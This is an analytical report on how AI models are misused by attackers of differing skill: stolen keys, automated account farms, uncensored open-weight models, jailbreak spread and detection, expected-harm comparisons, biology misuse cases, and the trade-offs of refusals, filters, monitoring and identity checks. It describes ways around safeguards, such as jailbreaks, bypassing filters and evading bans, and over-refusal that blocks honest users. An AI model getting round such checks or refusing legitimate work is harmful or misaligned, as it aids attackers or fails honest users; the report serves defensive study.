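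A stolen API key mainly defeats safeguards that depend on knowing who the customer is, such as identity checks, regional blocks and bans. The model can still refuse requests, and the provider can still screen them. A buyer who wants help with an obviously malicious request will therefore still need a jailbreak, but one who asks for harmless-looking pieces of work may need only the key. Blocking the key also cuts off the honest company that owns it, which may not know that anything is wrong.

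Attackers can also get accounts without stealing them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found free programs that sign up for accounts automatically, bypass bot checks, and pool many accounts together. UNC6201, a group linked to China, tried a program that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. UNC5673, another China-linked group that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts with software that anyone can download.

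Many people presumably use automatic sign-up programs just to save money. Methods can therefore also pass from unskilled users to skilled attackers, with state-linked groups adopting tools made for people who want to save money. A provider that ignored automatic sign-ups as a minor nuisance would leave these groups a way to gain access.

Thefts of AI keys may also be getting larger. In March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to models from many companies. The group planted credential-stealing code in them. Google warned that the attack on LiteLLM alone could have exposed a large number of keys.

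### Frameworks and models that anyone can download

Jailbreaks and stolen keys give someone access to a model, but an agent framework also supplies some knowledge of how to attack. Anthropic found that GTG-50020 and the French-speaking hacktivist both used public frameworks such as PentAGI, which let them work much like GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group.

This doesn't prove that they copied the Chinese group. Security testers write and share such frameworks for legitimate reasons, and GTG-1002 relied mostly on free tools, so all of these attackers may have drawn on the same public work. The effect on victims is much the same either way. In less than a year, a lone activist was able to run the kind of operation that a state group had built a private framework for.

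Expert knowledge can also spread as a file. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experimenting with a free add-on that gives a coding model details of more than 85,000 real security flaws reported to a Chinese website between 2010 and 2016. The add-on is meant to make the model examine code more like an experienced researcher, without the user having to read any of those details.

Modified open-weight models are the hardest to withdraw. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined models from which users had deliberately removed the training that makes them refuse requests. Between January 2024 and March 2026, people published 3,471 of these on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Others then made 8,164 compressed versions that are easier to run on a home computer, about 2.4 for each original.

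The people who modify models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. More than 1,000 accounts published originals, but just three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The models of one of those three have already disappeared from Hugging Face. Removing an original, or the copies on one of these accounts, leaves the copies stored elsewhere, which exist in several formats on different accounts and sites and on the computers of everyone who downloaded them.

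Modifying a model used to require some knowledge of its internals. In late 2025 someone released a free tool that let people without that knowledge do it with one command. The number of original modified models published each month then rose from about 89 to about 338, and the number of accounts that had published one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

But more models don't necessarily mean more misuse. 10a Labs also counted 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a modified model, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New applications began to appear much faster in mid-2025, months before the tool came out. The increase coincided with improvements to software that lets people install a model with a single command, so ease of use seems to have mattered more than the number of models.

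*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study of these models in cybercrime, found 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Fewer than 8% had more than 10,000 downloads, so a small number of popular models must account for most of the total. Download counts also don't measure the number of users, since one user or automated program can download the same model many times.

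Even the largest open-weight models lag behind the best commercial ones, and two-fifths of the repositories that 10a Labs found contain models small enough to run on a laptop. The gap hardly matters to a scammer who needs translations, but someone looking for unknown flaws in a security product would probably rather have a stolen key to a commercial model.

### How much a quick repair helps

The harm from a shared jailbreak depends on how many people adopt it and how long it works. Suppose 200 new people a day start using one:

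- If the provider takes 60 days to fix it, 200 × 60 = 12,000 people will have used it.
- If the provider takes 3 days, 200 × 3 = 600 people will have used it.

The quick repair prevents 95% of the copying without making the jailbreak any harder to discover. In practice, the number of new users would vary from day to day. A jailbreak that spread through a news story might get most of its users in the first three days, too early for the repair to stop them. One that spread as slowly as those in the collection by Shen and colleagues would barely have spread beyond Discord by the time of the repair. A provider that watched the forums and fixed each jailbreak within three weeks would, on average, have fixed it before it reached the websites.

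The same repair does much less against the person who found the jailbreak. Suppose she needs two days to find a new one whenever the old one stops working. If each jailbreak lasts 60 days, she has a working one for 60 days out of every 62, or 97% of the time. If each lasts three days, she has one for three days out of every five, or 60% of the time. Her access falls by a little more than a third, while the number of copiers falls by 95%.

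A skilled attacker can keep access for longer by looking for the next jailbreak before the current one fails, or by telling nobody about the one she has. Sharing a method makes it more dangerous but also easier for the provider to notice, while a private method could last for months. The jailbreaks researchers find online are therefore probably a poor guide to what the most careful attackers have.

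A fix also has to cover variations that nobody has posted yet. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a program to detect jailbreaks using one month of examples from 2023, then tested it on later ones. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. In a separate comparison, retraining the detector every week reduced the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%. The retraining used the detector's own decisions as labels, so nobody had to label new examples.

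These small percentages matter when people can keep trying. If someone copies 20 different jailbreaks from a website, and each independently has a 5.5% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one succeeds is 68%. With a 0.3% chance each, it is about 6%. Real jailbreaks resemble one another, so their chances aren't independent and 68% is probably too high. A provider might also ban the user before the twentieth attempt.

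The weekly retraining worked because most new jailbreaks were variations on old ones. Piet and colleagues found that it fails against completely new methods, since the detector labels them as harmless and then trains on those wrong labels. They also built a monitor that combines the possible jailbreak in a suspicious message with other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the detector but caught some new kinds that the detector missed. The study assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so it provides little evidence of how well the detector would work against a skilled person trying to beat it.

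Unskilled and skilled attackers require different responses, but their methods come from the same source. Fixing flaws quickly mainly defends against attackers who copy known methods. To learn what methods they will copy next month, a provider still has to study skilled people, including those who have never harmed anyone.

### When copying fails

Unskilled attackers who buy tools or services are often cheated. In 2023 Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and another service, but never received access to any of them. GTG-50021, a group that sold fake access to Claude, also gave its customers software that stole their real Anthropic login details. The group then sold those details to other resellers. Unskilled buyers would struggle to notice this kind of theft, and those who wanted the service for a crime can't easily report it to the police.

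Even buyers with no criminal purpose often don't get what they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to leading models. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers, often because the official service was expensive or unavailable in their country. Of 24 models tested across three of the services, 11 failed a check of whether they were the model advertised. On a set of medical questions, Google's own version of one Gemini model got 84% right, while the models the three services sold under that name got about 37%.

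The check compares a model's style of answering with known examples, so it can make mistakes. But four of the 17 services have already closed, and the operators of 15 gave no verifiable identity. Criminals who buy from resellers probably fare no better than these academics, who at least had reason to test what they were using.

A copier who gets a working model may still lack domain skill. Lin and colleagues asked nine of the 2023 services to write programs that would exploit two security flaws. Of the 50 programs they got, 22 were working code, but none of those broke into the test system. Most didn't attempt the attack, and some only printed a description of the flaw. In another test, people recognised 78% of the services' fraudulent emails as fraudulent, compared with 69% of those that criminals wrote without AI.

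Those results are now old. RAND's second test showed that by spring 2026 an agent could complete whole practice attacks with almost no help, so someone who copies a good framework and buys a stolen key may no longer need to understand the attack. This applies mainly to badly defended computers. In biology, a user who pastes in a copied jailbreak still has months of laboratory work to do, which takes skills that can't be passed on in a forum post.

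## Many small harms against a few large ones

Two people can agree about who misuses AI models and how much the models help, yet disagree about whom to defend against first. One may be struck by the number of fraud victims, and the other by how many people a single biological attack could kill. The simplest way to compare groups like these is to estimate how much harm each does in an average year:

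> Expected harm per year = number of actors × chance that each tries × chance of success × harm per success

The figures below are invented, and a unit of harm could be anything that allows a comparison, such as a loss of $1,000.

| | Actors | Chance that each tries | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary users** | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 5,000 |
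| **Opportunistic criminals** | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 100,000 |
| **Skilled actors** | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 100,000 |

The criminals succeed 1,000 times a year and the skilled actors 25 times, but each skilled attack does 40 times as much harm, so the two groups cause the same total harm.

### Three rankings from the same figures

Now suppose AI raises the criminals' chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4 and the skilled actors' chance from 0.5 to 0.6. The last row shows what happens if each skilled attack does ten times as much harm as in the first table.

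| | Total without AI | Total with AI | Added by AI | Harm from one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary users** | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 1 |
| **Opportunistic criminals** | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| **Skilled actors** | 100,000 | 120,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| **Skilled actors, ten times the harm** | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With the original figures, criminals do the most total harm and account for most of the harm AI adds, but a skilled actor carries out the worst single attack. If skilled attacks are ten times as harmful as those figures assume, skilled actors come first on all three measures. Between these two cases, one group can do more total harm while AI adds more harm through the other. For example, if a skilled attack does 10,000 units of harm, skilled actors do 300,000 units in total and criminals do 200,000, but AI adds 100,000 units through criminals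 and 50,000 through skilled actors.

A model's provider should care most about the harm the model adds, since that is all a refusal can prevent. A government also has to deal with harm that would have happened without the model, and a hospital planning for emergencies needs to know how bad one attack could get.

AI can also change how many people try. If a product as easy to misuse as Grok raised each ordinary user's chance of trying from 0.01 to 0.1, the total for ordinary users would rise from 5,000 to 50,000. That increase of 45,000 is more than twice what AI adds through skilled actors in the original example.

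### Putting real numbers into the formula

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated nearly the same four factors for nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur with at most $1,000 to espionage by a leading state. It used the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year instead of the chance that each one tries, and it measured harm in dollars. It then compared a world without useful AI with one in which attackers had the best models of October 2025 with no safeguards.

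AI increased the expected losses most for the amateur fraud. Among the other eight attacks, the increase was not clearly related to the attackers' skill.

The numbers are very uncertain. Nine human experts made estimates for one of the attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the rest, Murray and colleagues had Claude play five experts, and one human checked the results. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware attack, the humans expected a much larger increase in losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. In the invented example, a tenfold change was enough to reverse the ranking. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

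Even the losses from ordinary cybercrime are hard to measure. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, writes that widely quoted estimates are wrong by orders of magnitude, drawing on work with his colleague Dinei Florêncio. If one person in a survey of 1,000 wrongly reports losing $20,000, that answer adds $1 billion to the national total when the survey is scaled up to a country of 50 million adults.

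### Why most people escape targeted attacks

Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, tries to explain why most internet users ignore security advice yet rarely come to harm. There aren't enough attackers for each of the two billion internet users to face the kind engineers often imagine, who will try everything against one victim. Even two million attackers would have 1,000 users each to attack.

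Herley divides attacks for money into two kinds. A scalable attack, such as a fraudulent email sent to everyone, costs little more against a million people than against a thousand. Other attacks take work on each victim, so the attacker has to pick victims who will yield enough money to justify it. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he adds that such an attacker needs victims who are visibly worth much more than average, which rules out nearly everyone.

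Those victims are hard to find. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and that an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover his costs. He then needs a clue, such as a job title or a postcode, that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Few clues are that good, so he will miss most of the profitable victims.

AI can relax this constraint by making each attempt cheaper. If an attempt costs a hundredth as much, one success in 2,000 attempts is enough, and the clue only has to be five times as common among profitable victims as among other people. Many people whom Herley's attacker would have ignored then become worth attacking.

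Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. Attackers used to choose between studying a few victims closely and treating millions alike, but a language model could study each of the millions. To test this, they had models search half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. A model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool. Searching the whole collection for passwords and similar secrets cost roughly $60 to $100 with a model and $1.50 with the conventional tool. Without human help, a model also found that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could have used for blackmail.

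Carlini and colleagues thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but other attacks were already cheap. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that carried out a whole ransomware attack for about 70 cents. At that price, it would be worth extorting people and firms too small to interest today's gangs. Herley counted the long conversations in a scam as work that doesn't scale, but the Chinese dating studio had Claude hold them with thousands of people.

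Attackers may still find it hard to get paid. In Florêncio and Herley's account, thieves could steal many bank passwords but struggled to recruit "money mules", people who pass on the stolen money before the bank can reverse the transfer. A chatbot might write a better job advert for mules, but it can't open a bank account in its own name. But this obstacle has shrunk for other reasons. In 2014 Herley mentioned ransomware only as a possible way to make money, and it has since become a large criminal business.

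Herley recommends ranking attacks by their probable harm to the population, and dealing first with those that clearly succeed. That would put fraud well ahead of exotic attacks that nobody has carried out. But he was writing only about crime for profit. Terrorists don't need to recover their costs, and waiting for clear evidence of success would be a poor rule for an attack that could kill millions the first time it worked.

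### Who could complete every step

Sandberg and Nelson, in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), asked whether the many people with few resources or the few with great resources pose the greater biological risk. They treated an attack as a series of steps that the attacker must complete in full. In their model, weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, and an actor's chance of completing each step rises with power, from almost zero to near certainty.

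They concluded that if an attack occurred, a powerful actor would probably be behind it. The reason is that small differences at each step multiply. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance of completing any step, and ten powerful ones have a 90% chance:

- If an attack takes three steps, about 270 weak actors and seven powerful ones succeed.
- If it takes nine steps, we should expect 0.2 successes from the weak actors and 3.9 from the powerful ones.

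Sandberg and Nelson also found that weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. AI could have the same effect by making the steps easier. If AI raised the weak actors' chance of success at each of the nine steps from 30% to 50%, about 20 of them would complete all nine.

But AI may not help equally with every step. If it made eight of the nine steps certain but left the other with a one in 100,000 chance of success, even 10,000 weak actors would produce only 0.1 successes in total, on average. In the biology trials, hands-on laboratory work was still a serious obstacle.

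Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, believes there is one such obstacle, and that it is finding out how a new organism would spread in the real world. He puts this at tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps, or more. Only a well-funded programme that set out to do harm could manage it, in his view, so governments should look for such programmes instead of restricting large numbers of biologists. (He also describes Sandberg and Nelson as blaming the many weak actors, which is the reverse of their result.)

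Montague's figure is a judgement, since he has no measurements of how hard this step is. His argument also covers only new agents that could spread around the world, so it offers little reassurance about someone who wants to poison a few hundred people.

Neither model shows how likely each group is to try. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, considers states unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Terrorists and lone attackers, by contrast, have repeatedly tried to launch such attacks. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced people. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it is technically difficult, and that many more people would be motivated to attempt it if the technology spread.

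A powerful state might therefore have a 90% chance of succeeding at every step and still contribute almost nothing to expected harm, because it doesn't want to start a pandemic that would reach its own people. Sandberg and Nelson's chain starts with someone who already intends to attack, so it can't show how many such people there are.

### The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of people using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It believes it is the first private company to disclose such evidence from its own platform. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes. Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

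The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit its written results.

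In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu in mammals. The researcher's plan was at a very early stage, though their group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judges that these models provided mostly clerical help with data and planning.

In the third case, a customer of another reseller had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, write a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. This took about an hour, and the filters allowed it because the proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus.

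The last two cases concerned toxins that might become medicines or weapons. One researcher told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in official progress reports. The filters mostly let this work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons capable of mass killing, not to assess an expert's research on new compounds.

All of these people had the domain skill that the novices in the trials lacked, and some had access to suitable laboratories. Nobody outside their programmes knows whether any of them would try to hurt someone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein of Anthropic said the company didn't know whether the virus research in the first case was meant for a weapon. In the formula, these scientists would therefore have a high chance of success, but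 we don't know how likely they are to try.

They could also have written their own grant applications, so Claude seems to have saved them time more than it got them past an obstacle. Anthropic says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent threat. When it reviewed 30 days of use by institutions linked to hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases don't show that novices are harmless either. Anthropic points out that people who openly say they want to do harm tend to be unsophisticated, and its filters are likely to stop them. Case studies may leave out such attempts because there is little of interest to report.

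### Whether catastrophe should come first

The usual argument for putting catastrophes first is that a harm can be large enough to outweigh its low probability. An attack that would kill 100 million people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* adds that the worst biological disasters are disproportionately bad because they could endanger civilisation. On that view, one disaster that kills 100 million is worse than a hundred that each kill a million, since the survivors of the smaller ones can rebuild.

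A provider that overlooks a kind of fraud will hear from victims and can fix its safeguards before most of the harm occurs, but it can't rely on victims' reports to fix its safeguards against pandemics in time.

The expected toll depends on the yearly chance of an attack, and I made up the figure of one in 10,000. If the chance were one in 100, the expected toll would be a million deaths a year, and if it were one in a million, the toll would be 100. We can't tell from history which figure is right. Nobody has carried out such an attack in the past 80 years, but even if the yearly chance were one in 100, there would be about a 45% chance of going 80 years without one. People can therefore choose a high figure to justify putting biology first, or a low one to justify fighting fraud, and the evidence won't contradict them.

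In the study by Murray and colleagues, a few high guesses raised the human experts' average estimate of losses from AI-assisted ransomware above the middle half of the estimates. A company that planned for the average would be planning for losses well above what most of the experts estimated.

*Exaggerating the risks*, a series of essays by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes a related objection to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the danger from natural pandemics. Ord argues that the modern world differs so much from the past that humanity's long survival no longer proves the risk is tiny. *Exaggerating the risks* replies that this difference is no reason to think the risk is large. The same applies to AI and biological weapons. A company that can no longer show that its model is safe has good reason to be careful, but it hasn't learned that an attack is likely.

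If a catastrophe is treated as infinitely bad, any safeguard that might reduce its probability, however slightly, is worth more than ending all fraud. Herley noticed a similar problem in computer security, where anyone who treats an asset as infinitely valuable has to defend it against every possible attack and can't make trade-offs.

People who agree to put catastrophes first still have to decide which ones. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states, terrorist groups, and chemical and explosive attacks. Nelson co-authored the 2020 model, in which the lone wolf was usually not the most likely culprit. Testing whether an AI model helps with viruses also reveals little about chemical weapons, because the steps are different.

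Even when no one can measure the chance of a catastrophe, a provider can work out how likely it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of an attack that kills 100 million people, and that spending the same money on fraud prevention would prevent harm the provider considers as bad as 50 deaths a year. The safeguard is the better choice if the yearly chance of the attack is above one in a million, because halving a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths prevents an expected 50 deaths a year. Experts would still disagree about whether the chance is that high, but they would not need an exact estimate, and they could say which step in the chain led them to their judgment.

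## Which defences stop which attackers

Most safeguards work well against one group of attackers and badly against another. They also hinder honest users, and some only lead attackers to switch to another company's model.

### Refusal training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This mainly stops people who ask directly and don't know what to try after a refusal, including many ordinary users and novice criminals.

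The best evidence comes from the criminal forums. Hughes and colleagues found that members jailbroke early chatbots easily, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some switched to slower, less useful free models that they could run on their own machines. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough trouble and expense to hold back beginners but can't deter a motivated attacker.

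Prices might show how many people gave up, which forum complaints don't. In 2023 one seller offered to make fake nudes of any woman for $1 a picture, or $40 for fifty. Few people would have paid if ordinary chatbots had made such pictures on request. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices to see how well safeguards work. Prices could also rise because there were more customers, so the number of sales would matter too.

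Better training can make refusals much harder to get round. In tests reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks that ask for help with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get an answer from Astra, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many beginners would presumably give up before the twelfth attempt, but a professional could write a program to keep trying.

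Refusal training fails when a request looks harmless. The scammers who wanted translations gave the model little reason to refuse, and so did the malware developer who asked for one piece of code at a time. A model that refuses too readily also frustrates nurses, chemistry students and crime novelists who have legitimate requests. But a developer can sometimes improve safety and reduce needless refusals at the same time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

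### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is a separate AI system that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. Anthropic has published a list of what the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models, should block. It sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders. The filters should block all of them.
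- High-risk uses, such as breaking into a system or writing an exploit, are also routine work for security testers. The filters should block these until Anthropic has a better way to limit them to people it trusts.
- Low-risk uses, such as scanning public systems, mostly help defenders. The filters allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw, should go through.

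Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models in order to block more dangerous requests.

Filters can act sooner than bans. Guru and colleagues describe safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block prohibited activity "at the request level", while it is happening. Such filters still work when the attacker uses somebody else's API key.

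A filter can block many honest requests because honest users are so numerous. Suppose people send a model a million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 2% of the others will block 990 malicious requests and 19,980 honest ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are honest.

In June 2026, one reported weakness in Fable 5's filters led to every user losing access. Amazon had found a way round the filters, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls. These barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with different safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government's letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m. and users had lost access to Fable by about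 10 p.m. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out. Access returned on 1 July.

The weakness may have been minor. Anthropic called it an edge case that involved only routine defensive work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that every model tested could produce the same exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. An older model answers any request the filter blocks, so a wrongly blocked request is less disruptive for the user.

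These filters do little about everyday misuse. Anthropic puts fraud and scams outside their scope, although other filters cover some of what these exclude.

### How much expert effort the safeguards withstand

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs specialists who try to get past companies' safeguards. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request.

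The effort needed to jailbreak a single model also varies widely with the type of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's testing team says it took about five hours to get one model to help with a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the improvement in safeguards to companies' effort and investment rather than to more capable models. A strong result in biology therefore gives little reassurance about harassment or fraud.

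For hacking, a good result is also measured in hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what was probably the same test. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

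Six hours of specialist work is a serious obstacle to a beginner, unless someone posts the result online. An intelligence service could spend weeks on such work. But the company may ban real attackers while they are still trying, a difficulty that official testers probably don't face.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It then estimated what an attacker with its tools would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Breaking Grok 4.5 would cost an estimated $58 across every subject, or $24 for hacking alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

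Almost anyone can afford $58, but $14,000 would put off most teenagers, though perhaps not the criminal who demanded at least $75,000 from each victim in 2025. The estimate covers only the attacks that FAR.AI tried. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. For some models, FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten, so its estimates probably overstate the cost for skilled attackers.

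### Monitoring accounts and banning them

A provider that looks at an account's whole history can notice signs of misuse that no single message reveals. A request for help with one love letter is ordinary, but someone who sends love letters to forty people and records what each has paid is probably running a scam. Monitoring is therefore a more promising defence against fraud than refusals. It also helps against hackers who divide an attack into innocent-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did.

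OpenAI combines monitoring with refusal training. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. The stricter rules don't apply to most people, but an honest security tester whom OpenAI flags by mistake gets a less useful model.

Bans work badly when new accounts are easy to get. The man in Bangladesh who produced fake news had 29 Claude accounts, and the operator of the covert platform for life scientists returned within days of a ban. Hughes and colleagues found a lively trade in resold chatbot accounts, along with requests for help evading bans. In 2026 forum members also talked more about "phone farms", collections of mobile phones used to get round technology companies' restrictions on particular devices. An attacker with stolen keys does not need to get a new account.

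Still, a banned attacker can lose more than the account. Anthropic uses what it learns from each operation to improve its safeguards, and shares information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. A state group may mind this more than a scammer does, because it has secret methods that could be exposed.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a provider can't look for patterns of misuse across conversations without examining some of those conversations.

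### Identity checks and trusted access

Security testers need a model to do many things that would be crimes if a stranger did them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders keep using its models for some of this riskier work. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of one model, with extra safeguards on the form for general use.

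The best-known test of restricted access came from GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminals who wanted a pre-release Claude model. They never reached the model, although they had a good deal of practice at defeating identity checks. One of their systems opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and passed identity verification automatically. Another tricked people into proving their identity on a fake page, then took over the verified session.

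This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from one group, and Anthropic doesn't explain what stopped each attempt. The same criminals had little trouble using released models through other people's keys. A model that few people are allowed to use is presumably much easier to protect than one with millions of customers.

Identity checks are weakest against people with genuine credentials. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases might have passed a qualifications check. An intelligence service could set up a real security company and apply in its name. These checks should keep out most beginners and many criminals, but a provider still needs to watch what its approved users do.

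Requiring users to prove that they are trustworthy disadvantages capable people who can't. A self-taught researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software may have a better reason to look for flaws than many people with a company email address.

### Holding back the strongest models

Withholding a model from release keeps it from attackers of every skill level, unless someone steals it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic studied the hacking abilities of its most capable model so that it could design safeguards before making the model widely available. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections.

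The delay also gives defenders a chance to fix flaws that the model can exploit. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. If Astra had already been public, a criminal could have found the same flaws without reporting them.

Delaying a model's release makes honest users wait as long as attackers, along with any defenders the company hasn't chosen for early access. Those defenders may be worse off if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime. A delay is easiest to justify when the company uses the time to get particular flaws fixed.

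### Limits on harmful features

A simple limit on a product can stop many ordinary users because they seldom put up with much trouble. X's restrictions on Grok, for example, seem to have deterred most casual users.

Limits are much less effective against specialists. Hughes and colleagues note that some sellers of fake nudes have the time and skill to retrain a model or combine several tools. The researchers also want governments to regulate the large platforms' business models, because no design can fix the problem alone.

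The limit does little harm to honest users in this case, since few of them urgently need to change a stranger's clothes in an image. Fraud is harder to limit with so little harm to honest users, because the Chinese dating studio relied on the same features as legitimate companion apps.

### Protecting likely victims

Some defences work whichever model the attacker uses and whatever AI companies do. Two-factor authentication would have protected many of the FortiGate devices that the Russian-speaking criminal broke into.

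Faster updates help in the same way. When developers publish a fix for a security flaw, anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000. Users hadn't yet received the fixes. Shortening that delay would protect them against beginners, criminals and state groups, though a few hurried updates would break something.

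Updates can't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. But state-backed groups often rely on known flaws too, so installing updates would still leave them fewer ways in.

People facing scams and image abuse depend more on banks and social networks. A bank can delay an unusual payment, and a social network can remove a scam advert or a sexual image. It is less clear how much harm these measures would prevent than it is for software updates. Their big advantage over refusals is that a scammer who can replace ChatGPT in an afternoon still has to find victims and get paid. Banks would also delay some honest customers' payments by mistake.

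### Whom the safety frameworks have in mind

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that state when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds for biology concern beginners, though the companies define beginners differently. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to people with low to medium resources.

Higher thresholds concern more capable attackers. OpenAI's 2025 framework set the higher threshold at a model that could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, and Anthropic's set it at one that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

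OpenAI defines Critical, its highest threshold for hacking, by a model's abilities, without mentioning an attacker. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level. The definition fits the view that skill no longer identifies dangerous users, because a model that could do all this alone would be nearly as useful to a beginner as to an expert.

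The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both low-skill and expert attackers. For hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, companies must consider whether a model makes it much easier to become an attacker and whether it greatly increases the damage an attack could do. The second risk matters more for people who could already carry out an attack.

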